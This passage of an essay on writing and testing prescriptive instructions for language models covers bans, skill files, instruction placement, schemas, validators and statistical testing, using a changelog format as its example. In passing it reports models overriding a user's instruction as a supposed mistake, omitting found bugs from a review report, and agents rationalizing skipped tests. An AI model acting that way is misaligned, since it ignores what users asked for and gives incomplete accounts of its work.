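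*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that most of the open models it tested were almost perfect on ordinary prompts and that all were much worse on negated ones. The word "not" shifted the models' preferences in the right direction, but not far enough. The researchers attribute the failures to attention in the late layers, which promotes simple shortcuts, and disabling it greatly improved accuracy. Rana also found that the late layers determined the outcome, but in that study attention made the forbidden word less likely, while the feed-forward networks, the other main part of each layer, made it more likely. The tasks differ, so both accounts may be right. Under either account, the failures don't mean that the model missed the word "not".

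Small changes in wording also matter. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation was a prefix, as in "unlikely", or the separate word "not". In *This is not a Disimprovement*, Barreto and Jana tried prompts that included a warning or assigned the model a persona. These prompts raised overall accuracy on negated statements by at most 3.17%, but raised it by up to 25.14% on one type of question with distractors.

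#### The study of 16 models

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, a study of negation, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models for their verdicts on 14 moral dilemmas. They did not instruct the models to avoid the actions, so the study does not test whether models obey prohibitions. It is easy to mistake for such a test when reading *Benchmarking LLM Competence*, which summarizes it as showing that open models approve of forbidden actions in 77% of cases when the negation is simple and in every case when it is compound.

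Each dilemma came with a proposal, such as "They should override the patient's refusal", and the model had to agree or disagree. Elkins and Chun also used the negated proposal ("They should not...") and two longer versions that added a goal and a condition. They ran each version 30 times per model. A consistent model should give the same verdict on the action however the proposal is worded.

Four small open models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, endorsed the action 24% of the time when the proposal was worded plainly, 77% when it used "should not" and 100% when it used a longer negation. Most commercial models' answers changed less with the wording, but several still shifted substantially. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was 57% less sensitive to the wording than the ordinary version.

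The 77% and 100% are too high, because disagreeing with "They should not override the refusal" counted as endorsing the override. A model might disagree because it considers the action permissible or has no firm view. When people coded a sample of responses in more detail, they found that the simple count overstated endorsement by 38%. Elkins and Chun say they did not test whether models obey instructions. Their results are a reason to test prohibitions on small models, but they don't measure how often a model would break one.

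### Prohibitions in skill files

*Category 2*, wenbo97's catalogue of techniques for writing skill files, finds lists of prohibitions in about 18% of skills, or 410 files. It recommends them when a mistake has recurred in earlier runs, or when a wrong action would have serious consequences.

The catalogue's good example comes from a skill for diagnosing software faults. One rule requires the agent to reject its own output if it contains phrases such as "check your config" without specifics. Another forbids it to mark a hypothesis as confirmed without the user's explicit agreement. The bad example is "Don't make mistakes. Be careful with the analysis." An agent can search its draft for "check your config" but can't check whether it was careful. The catalogue counts how many files use each technique but doesn't measure whether the techniques work.

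*Agent Skills* (Osmani, 2026) describes a different kind of prohibition. Osmani, a software engineer, publishes 20 skills that make coding agents follow steps they tend to skip, such as writing a specification or a test. Each skill has what Osmani calls an anti-rationalization table, which lists excuses for skipping the work and a prepared answer to each. The answer to "I'll write tests later" is that there is no later. The answer to the excuse that a task is too simple to need a specification is that it still needs one, but five lines are enough.

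Osmani reasons that language models are very good at producing plausible arguments for a shortcut. A plain ban leaves those arguments unanswered. For the changelog, the excuse might be that ISO dates are clearer to international readers. The writer could answer it in the instruction by stating that every reader is in one office and uses day-first dates.

Some of the evidence on disagreement supports answering a model's excuses in advance. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected a document's claim in Zahraei and colleagues' study, it usually argued that the document was untrustworthy, and a prompt could include a reply to that argument. A table of excuses would help less with GPT-4o, which rarely argued. Listing an excuse could also prompt a model to use it, just as forbidding a word can prompt a model to use that word. Osmani reports no measurements. The project has more than 27,000 stars on GitHub,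 which shows that developers like it but doesn't show whether agents obey it.

### When a ban helps, does nothing or backfires

A ban is most useful when the model would probably follow the convention and the positive instruction doesn't clearly exclude it. It also works better when few alternatives remain. A changelog normally runs in one of two directions, so "not newest first" almost amounts to "oldest first". "No ISO dates" still lets the model choose between 17/07/2026, 07/17/2026 and 17 July 2026, so that ban needs a stated format beside it. Stating what to use matters even more in web design, where there are hundreds of fonts and colours.

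Bans that a model can check at every word, such as Mittal's ban on commas, also seem to hold up well in crowded prompts.

Forbidding a convention by name does little when the model wasn't going to use it, or when the wording is too vague to check. The ban can also fail completely if the model treats it as a mistake, as when a reasoning model read "not the Tower of Hanoi" in a puzzle as a typo. Explaining the ban might help there ("the rules differ from the Tower of Hanoi in the following way"), but a more emphatic "not" probably wouldn't.

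A ban can suggest something the model wouldn't have thought of, but an obedient model can also apply a ban too widely. Claude Fable 5.1 uses less formatting than earlier models, and Anthropic warns that its own prompt against lists and bold text can make that model drop structure that the content needs. Anthropic has seen a related effect in code review with Opus 4.8, which may find bugs but leave them out of its report when told not to "nitpick". A ban written for an old model can therefore do harm on a new one. Fioca and colleagues limit this risk with an exception that tells the model to keep an existing website's established style.

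The evidence doesn't support the claim that instructions must forbid the convention by name. Rana compared a ban with no instruction at all, and the design prompts mix bans with targets. None of this work compares a clear positive instruction with the same instruction plus a ban, which would test the claim. A team can test this on its own prompt by running "oldest entry first" 50 times with "not newest first" and 50 times without. If the model complies every time without the ban, the ban isn't needed.

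## How should a prescriptive instruction be written and checked?

Suppose the team's first attempt is "Write the changelog with the oldest entry first, day-first dates and full sentences." The team can strengthen this instruction in six stages. Some stages have better evidence than others, and a given model may not need all six.

Start with the exact target:

> Write CHANGELOG.md with one section per release, oldest release first, so that each new release goes at the end of the file. Head each section with the version number and the date, written DD/MM/YYYY. Under the heading, describe the changes in one paragraph of full sentences.

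This rules out readings that the first attempt allowed, such as applying "oldest entry first" to the changes within a release. Anthropic suggests showing a prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task, because wording that confuses the colleague will probably confuse the model too. Agents seem to follow explicit requests like this. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents project instruction files and found from the logs that the agents followed them well, although the files didn't make them significantly better at fixing bugs.

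Then name the convention to avoid:

> Do not list the newest release first, write dates as YYYY-MM-DD, or use bulleted or numbered lists.

This line may be redundant with such an exact target, but if the team does include a ban, it should be specific. Osmani (2026), in *Getting the most out of Opus 5.5 in Claude and Claude Code*, says that telling that model to avoid a generic look mostly swaps one default design for another, while listing particular patterns to avoid works much better. Osmani also advises checking what the model chose instead and extending the list if necessary, so new defaults can still be a problem.

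Give the reason:

> New staff read this file from top to bottom as a history of the project. They all work in one office and use day-first dates.

A model could work out from this that it should spell out abbreviations, which the rules don't mention. The second sentence also answers the objection about American readers. Anthropic recommends including reasons but gives no figures for how much they help.

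Set the scope and the exceptions:

> These rules apply only to CHANGELOG.md. Leave dates in code, file names and quoted error messages unchanged. Remove the line saying that this file follows Keep a Changelog.

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) shows what happens without this stage. Claude Code's system prompt used to tell the model to write no code comments by default and never more than one short line. This instruction was wrong for users who wanted fuller documentation and for some very complex code. Anthropic also found that the system prompt, skills and user gave conflicting instructions about comments in some requests.

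Say what to do in case of doubt:

> If you can't find the date of a release, ask before you write the file. If anything else contradicts these rules, follow the rules and mention the contradiction in your reply.

Models rarely mention contradictions unless asked. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models contradictory instructions. Among replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, a keyword check found that at most 2.92% flagged the conflict or hedged. In *ConInstruct* (2025), a general instruction to point out conflicts and request clarification worked, but models also asked for clarification when there was no conflict. The clause above therefore names the one case in which the model should stop. Osmani suggests a similarly narrow rule for Claude Code, under which the model stops only when it can't continue without the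 user or before it does anything destructive.

Finally, add an example that follows every rule:

```
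## 1.0.0, 28/04/2026
The first release imports contacts from a spreadsheet and exports them as a PDF.

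## 1.1.0, 17/07/2026
Users can now merge duplicate contacts. The import no longer fails on empty rows.
```

The example includes two releases because one can't show the order, and both days are above 12 so that nobody can read the dates month-first. Anthropic's prompting guide calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer format, but recommends varying them so that the model doesn't copy accidental features. From this example, a model might infer that every paragraph should be short. In July 2026, Anthropic also warned that examples of tool use now confine its newest models to a narrow range of options. That is a drawback when the team wants variety, which it doesn't for a fixed format.

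### Examples that contradict the instruction

A conversation or file can also contain examples that nobody intended as examples. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) measured how strongly these pull a model away from an instruction. In the simplest version, a user told the model to answer every question with "USA". Camassa and Shiller wrote the model's first 1 to 50 answers themselves, all "EU", then asked one more question. A model that followed the instruction would still answer "USA".

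One study tested 13 models on five instructions that each required a fixed phrase as the answer. Averaged over conversation lengths, compliance ranged from 1% for Qwen3-235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B. Compliance fell to 50% or less after a single contrary answer for GPT-5.2 with reasoning off, and after 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It also depended on what the phrase said. Opus 4.6 complied 87% of the time when the phrase was true or matched its trained values ("I love being helpful"), and 6% of the time when it was false or conflicted with those values.

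Average compliance was higher when the answers varied, as with translations or code (43%, compared with 27% for fixed phrases). Camassa and Shiller conclude that variety makes models more likely to follow the instruction. GPT-5.2 followed the "USA" instruction 10% of the time, but an instruction to write a few sentences on a set topic 79% or 94% of the time, depending on the topic. The explanation doesn't fit every model, since Llama 3.3 followed the "USA" instruction 99% of the time and the topic instructions only 51% or 73%. If it holds for changelogs, old entries will affect the dates more than the prose, because dates are short and all have the same form.

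Camassa and Shiller ran two models with and without reasoning, and both complied more often with it. GPT-5.2's compliance rose from 17% to 64% on fixed phrases and from 57% to 92% on varied answers. Hermes-4 70B's rose from 2% to 68% and from 4% to 60%. These large gains count against the idea that reasoning makes models treat instructions as suggestions. But one of Hermes's failures fits that idea closely. The user had asked for Russian translations in a conversation that already contained 43 French ones. Hermes's reasoning went back and forth, then concluded that the user probably wanted French and that the instruction was a mistake. In another failure, its reasoning settled on "USA", but it answered "EU".

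Camassa and Shiller also told six models that the user had supplied the earlier answers and that the instruction still applied. Five improved, including Gemma-3 12B (from 14% to 54%) and GPT-5.2 (from 73% to 90%), but Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%. The average gain was 8 percentage points, which could easily be chance given how much the models differed. Camassa and Shiller attribute Llama's fall to noise because they ran only 15 trials at each conversation length, but noise does not easily explain a 48-point drop across all the lengths.

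For the changelog, the contrary pattern would be an existing file in the usual format. The team could tell the model that the old entries follow an earlier style, but converting them first is safer because it removes the pattern. An existing file may influence the model less than the contrary text did in this study, where that text appeared as the model's own answers. The coding agents in Wu's study mostly followed their instruction file even though the existing code did something else.

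### Where to put the instruction

If instructions still contradict each other, their position affects which one the model follows. Laddha and colleagues wrote 1,080 scenarios, such as choosing where to save a file or how to capitalize a field name. They kept the wording fixed and moved the instructions around. They ran most models with thinking both on and off, for a total of 26 combinations of model and setting. A program scored all of the replies, almost 1.9 million.

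Of the replies that followed one of two contradictory lines in the same message, 72% to 95% followed the first. When the lines were in separate messages, only 23% to 63% followed the earlier one. A rule should therefore come before anything in the same message that might contradict it. If the contradiction is in a different message, it is often better to put the rule in the later one.

Putting a policy in the system prompt was less reliable than developers might expect. Every Qwen model followed the policy in fewer than half of its conflicts with later lines, although the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank instructions by source, followed it in 63% and 76%. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed the same policy more often when it was in a labelled user message, by 6 to 49 percentage points across all 26 combinations. This difference may not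 be due to the system role, because these models' chat formats also put the tool descriptions in the system prompt, and the experiment couldn't separate the two effects.

Numbering the instructions by priority helped some models but wasn't reliable. With thinking on, Qwen3.5-27B followed the priority order in 98.5% of the replies that chose one of the options, but in only 87.1% of all usable replies, because some chose none.

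These results come from open-weight models and mostly from one-line instructions. Anthropic says its earlier models sometimes needed repeated instructions or favoured those near the end of the prompt, and that it has been able to delete the repeats for its newest models. The experiment also set one instruction against another, so it can't show where to put an instruction that competes only with habit.

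### The case against detailed rules

The six stages turn one sentence into a page, and the extra text can make a model less likely to solve the task. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took maths, question-answering and coding tasks that a model had already solved. From each correct solution, they derived five constraints that the solution already met, on method, length, style, keywords and structure. They then gave the model the same task with these constraints added. The original solution would still have been correct, but even the best of the 21 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved only 91.4% of the tasks again. Models with 32 to 72 billion parameters solved between 65% and 82%.

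Constraints don't explain all of this loss. Because Qi and colleagues kept only tasks that the model had solved, any change to the prompt could only lower the score. As a control, they tested six models on longer rewordings of the maths problems, without added constraints. The models solved 92.6% to 97.9% of these, compared with 86.5% to 91.3% of the problems with constraints. Rewording therefore accounts for roughly half of the loss or more in five of the six models, though Qi and colleagues call its effect negligible. The constraints themselves account for the remaining loss of about 3 to 8 percentage points. Losses were often larger in coding, which had no such control.

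The kind of constraint matters as well. When Qi and colleagues added a single constraint, the smaller models solved about 77% of the tasks again with a length limit or a keyword rule, 84% with a prescribed method, and 85% with a prescribed structure. These figures suggest that the changelog's rules about order and paragraphs would reduce task performance less than a word limit would.

Attention to the constraints was also higher in failed solutions than in successful ones. Li and colleagues, by contrast, linked broken constraints to too little attention. Both findings are only correlations, but they are compatible, since a model could follow the constraints closely and still lose track of the problem.

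Anthropic's experience supports shorter prompts. By July 2026, it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. It replaced the old rules about comments with one sentence telling the model to write code that reads like the surrounding code, matching its comment density, naming and idiom. Anthropic now advises against overconstraining skills "except in highly important areas", and says skills work best when they record what is particular to a team or product.

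That result may not apply to formats. If the evaluations mainly check whether the code works, they could miss a decline in how well models follow a house style. An instruction to match the surroundings also favours whatever convention is already there. In a changelog that uses ISO dates, for example, it would lead the model to use an ISO date for the new entry.

Every's *The Case Against Skills* (2026) makes a similar argument about skill files. Mike Taylor, Every's head of tech consulting, thinks recent models have absorbed most of what popular skills teach, and that forcing a model away from its training makes mistakes more likely. Every cites an early version of a benchmark in which 39 of 49 software engineering skills had no effect on performance.

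The current version of *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 98 skills, with ten tasks for each. Agents attempted each task with and without the skill, in four combinations of model and harness. On average, they passed 76.6% of the checks without the skills and 76.9% with them. Four skills helped significantly, two did harm, and 92 had no detectable effect. Testing 98 skills at the 5% level would produce up to about five significant results by chance, so the six detected effects are uncertain.

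The two largest effects are more convincing because the logs show what caused them. One skill raised the pass rate by 17.7 points by leading agents to use a software library they were expected to use. Without the skill, agents left the library out in half of the runs. Another skill lowered the pass rate by 17.0 points because its templates overrode explicit instructions in the task, such as where to put files. A skill file meant to stop agents from following one convention can therefore make them follow another.

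Project instruction files also make agents more expensive to run, by over 20% in the study by Gloaguen and colleagues. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no measurable gain in correctness from files of general style advice, although one way of supplying them reduced unnecessary test runs. Studies of correctness are a reason to leave out general advice, but they are little help in deciding whether to include a house rule such as day-first dates, which the team doesn't expect to improve its code.

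### What to prescribe and what to leave to the model

A detail belongs in the instruction if the team would reject the result without it and the model doesn't reliably produce it unprompted. The changelog's order, dates and paragraphs meet both conditions. The instruction probably doesn't need to mention version numbers in the headings, since almost any model will include them. It also doesn't need to specify sentence length if nobody on the team minds how long the sentences are.

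Information most clearly belongs in an instruction when the model couldn't already have it. Bakal (2026), in *Knowledge Activation*, points out that models learn public conventions from open-source code but aren't trained on a company's own naming rules, deployment limits or compliance policies.

The condition is stricter for procedures. The team should prescribe steps only if someone, such as an auditor, needs those steps, and otherwise describe an acceptable result. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same skills in nine combinations of model and harness. On 36.78% of the tasks, the skills helped in some combinations and hurt in others, partly because some agents struggled to carry out or adapt the recommended procedure. The paper also recommends keeping the acceptance criteria fixed when the method changes. For the changelog,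 one such criterion is "every statement must match the merged code." "Open every merged change before you describe it" is a step, and it is worth adding because developers' titles are sometimes wrong.

### Checks outside the wording

The surest way to get a mechanical format right is to produce it with code rather than ask the model for it. The model can return a list of releases as data, and a few lines of code can sort them, write the dates and print the file. The code sets the order, so the model can't put the newest release first.

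#### Output restricted to a schema

A schema can fix the structure of that data. At each step, a model gives every possible next token $v$ a probability $p_t(v)$. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break the schema and rescales the rest. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) writes this as

$$q_t(v) = \frac{p_t(v)\,\mathbf{1}[v \in V_t]}{\sum_{u \in V_t} p_t(u)}$$

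where $V_t$ is the set of tokens that the schema allows at step $t$. Strict mode, which ended the stray fields in Pi's edit tool, presumably works this way.

The method guarantees the form of the output but not its content. Suppose the model was about to write 2026-07-17, but the schema requires two digits, a slash, two digits, a slash and four digits. The model can write "20" but must then write a slash, and it might finish with 20/07/2026, which is a valid date but three days after the intended one.

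Measurements also show that a correctly formatted tool call is not always a correct one. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a schema raised Qwen3-8B's share of correctly formatted calls by 15.5 percentage points, but its share of correct calls by only 5.5 points. The Llama and Mistral models already produced valid calls and gained nothing. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) scores valid structure and correct content separately, and a team should do the same.

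A schema can also make the content worse. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that very small models may need room to work out an answer, which a rigid schema doesn't leave. *ExtractBench* (2026) reports that accuracy can fall on complex schemas, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each support only part of the standard schema language. Field names matter too, because the model writes the name before the value. Naming a field `date_dd_mm_yyyy` instead of `date` puts the required format just before the value.

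#### A validator with retry

If the model writes the file itself, a program can check it afterwards. Bakal's term for a script of this kind inside a skill is a validator. This one covers the changelog's three main rules:

```python
import re
from datetime import datetime

def check(text):
    errors, dates = [], []
    for heading in re.findall(r"^## (.+)$", text, re.M):
        try:
            dates.append(datetime.strptime(heading.split(", ")[1], "%d/%m/%Y"))
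        except (IndexError, ValueError):
            errors.append(f"Use a version and a DD/MM/YYYY date: {heading}")
    if dates != sorted(dates):
        errors.append("Put the oldest release first.")
    if re.search(r"^\s*([-*+]|\d+\.)\s", text, re.M):
        errors.append("Replace the list with a paragraph of full sentences.")
    return errors
```

The harness runs the script and returns any errors to the model, which tries again. Attempts at the same file are rarely independent, because the habit that caused the first failure is still there. If they were independent, a 20% failure rate would leave only 0.8% of files wrong after three attempts ($0.2^3$). In the study by Kwon and colleagues, telling models that they had broken a rule helped only partly. The harness should therefore stop after a few attempts and report the failure instead of accepting the last file.

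The script can't check whether the descriptions are true, the sentences are complete, or the day and month are in the right order. It would also pass an empty file, so it needs a list of releases to check against. A second pass by a strong model, like the self-reflection that Li and colleagues tried, can catch some of these faults, but that model also makes mistakes. Repeating the rules after the thinking is less attractive because it reduced accuracy in the experiments by Fu and colleagues.

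#### Steps that leave evidence

Neither a schema nor a validator shows how the model did the work. To check that the agent read every merged change, the team can require each statement to cite the identifier of the change it is based on, then compare those identifiers with the harness's log of the files the agent opened. Osmani similarly advises that in large audits, one agent should check the evidence from each of the others before accepting that agent's report.

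The log is better evidence than the model's own account, which may name the prescribed method even when the model used another. However, the log shows only that the agent opened a change, not that it understood the code or used it in the description.

### Testing each clause

To check an instruction, the tester writes down what counts as a failure before looking at any output. The tester then collects realistic inputs, including a long session and an existing file in the old format, runs the full instruction on all of them, and repeats the runs with one clause removed at a time. Each version should get the same inputs, as in the paired runs by Han and colleagues.

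Running the model is a more reliable check on an instruction than asking the model whether it will comply. In Camassa and Shiller's study, Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction 14% of the time and then followed it 93% of the time. Having to make a prediction first also changed what some models did. Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance, for example, fell from 41% to 14%.

If every run is clean, the team can calculate how high the true failure rate might still be. If that rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

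$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For more than about 20 runs, $3/n$ is a good approximation. The formula assumes the runs are independent draws from the work the team will actually do, so three hundred runs on one easy file only show that the instruction works on that file.

Comparing two versions also takes more runs than most people expect. Suppose the instruction fails 10 times in 50 without the ban on ISO dates and 3 times in 50 with it. If the ban did nothing, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. With twice as many runs and the same failure rates, that chance falls below 1%. If six clauses were tested and none had any effect, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least one passed a 5% test, so a clause that barely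 passes is worth retesting on new inputs.

Removing one clause at a time can also make a useful clause look unnecessary. If the target and the ban both prevent bullets, removing either may change nothing, but removing both would let the bullets return. The team should therefore test the shortened instruction again before adopting it.

The results apply only to the model and harness that produced them. Taylor found that some skills Claude Opus 4.8 had needed to avoid mistakes made Claude Fable 5 worse. Changing only the harness can matter as much. When Han and colleagues ran one model in two harnesses, the measured effect of 40 of the 98 skills changed direction, though many of those effects were close to zero. The team should keep its inputs and validator with the project and rerun the test whenever the model or harness changes. The rerun should include the versions with clauses removed,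 because a newer model may no longer need those clauses.
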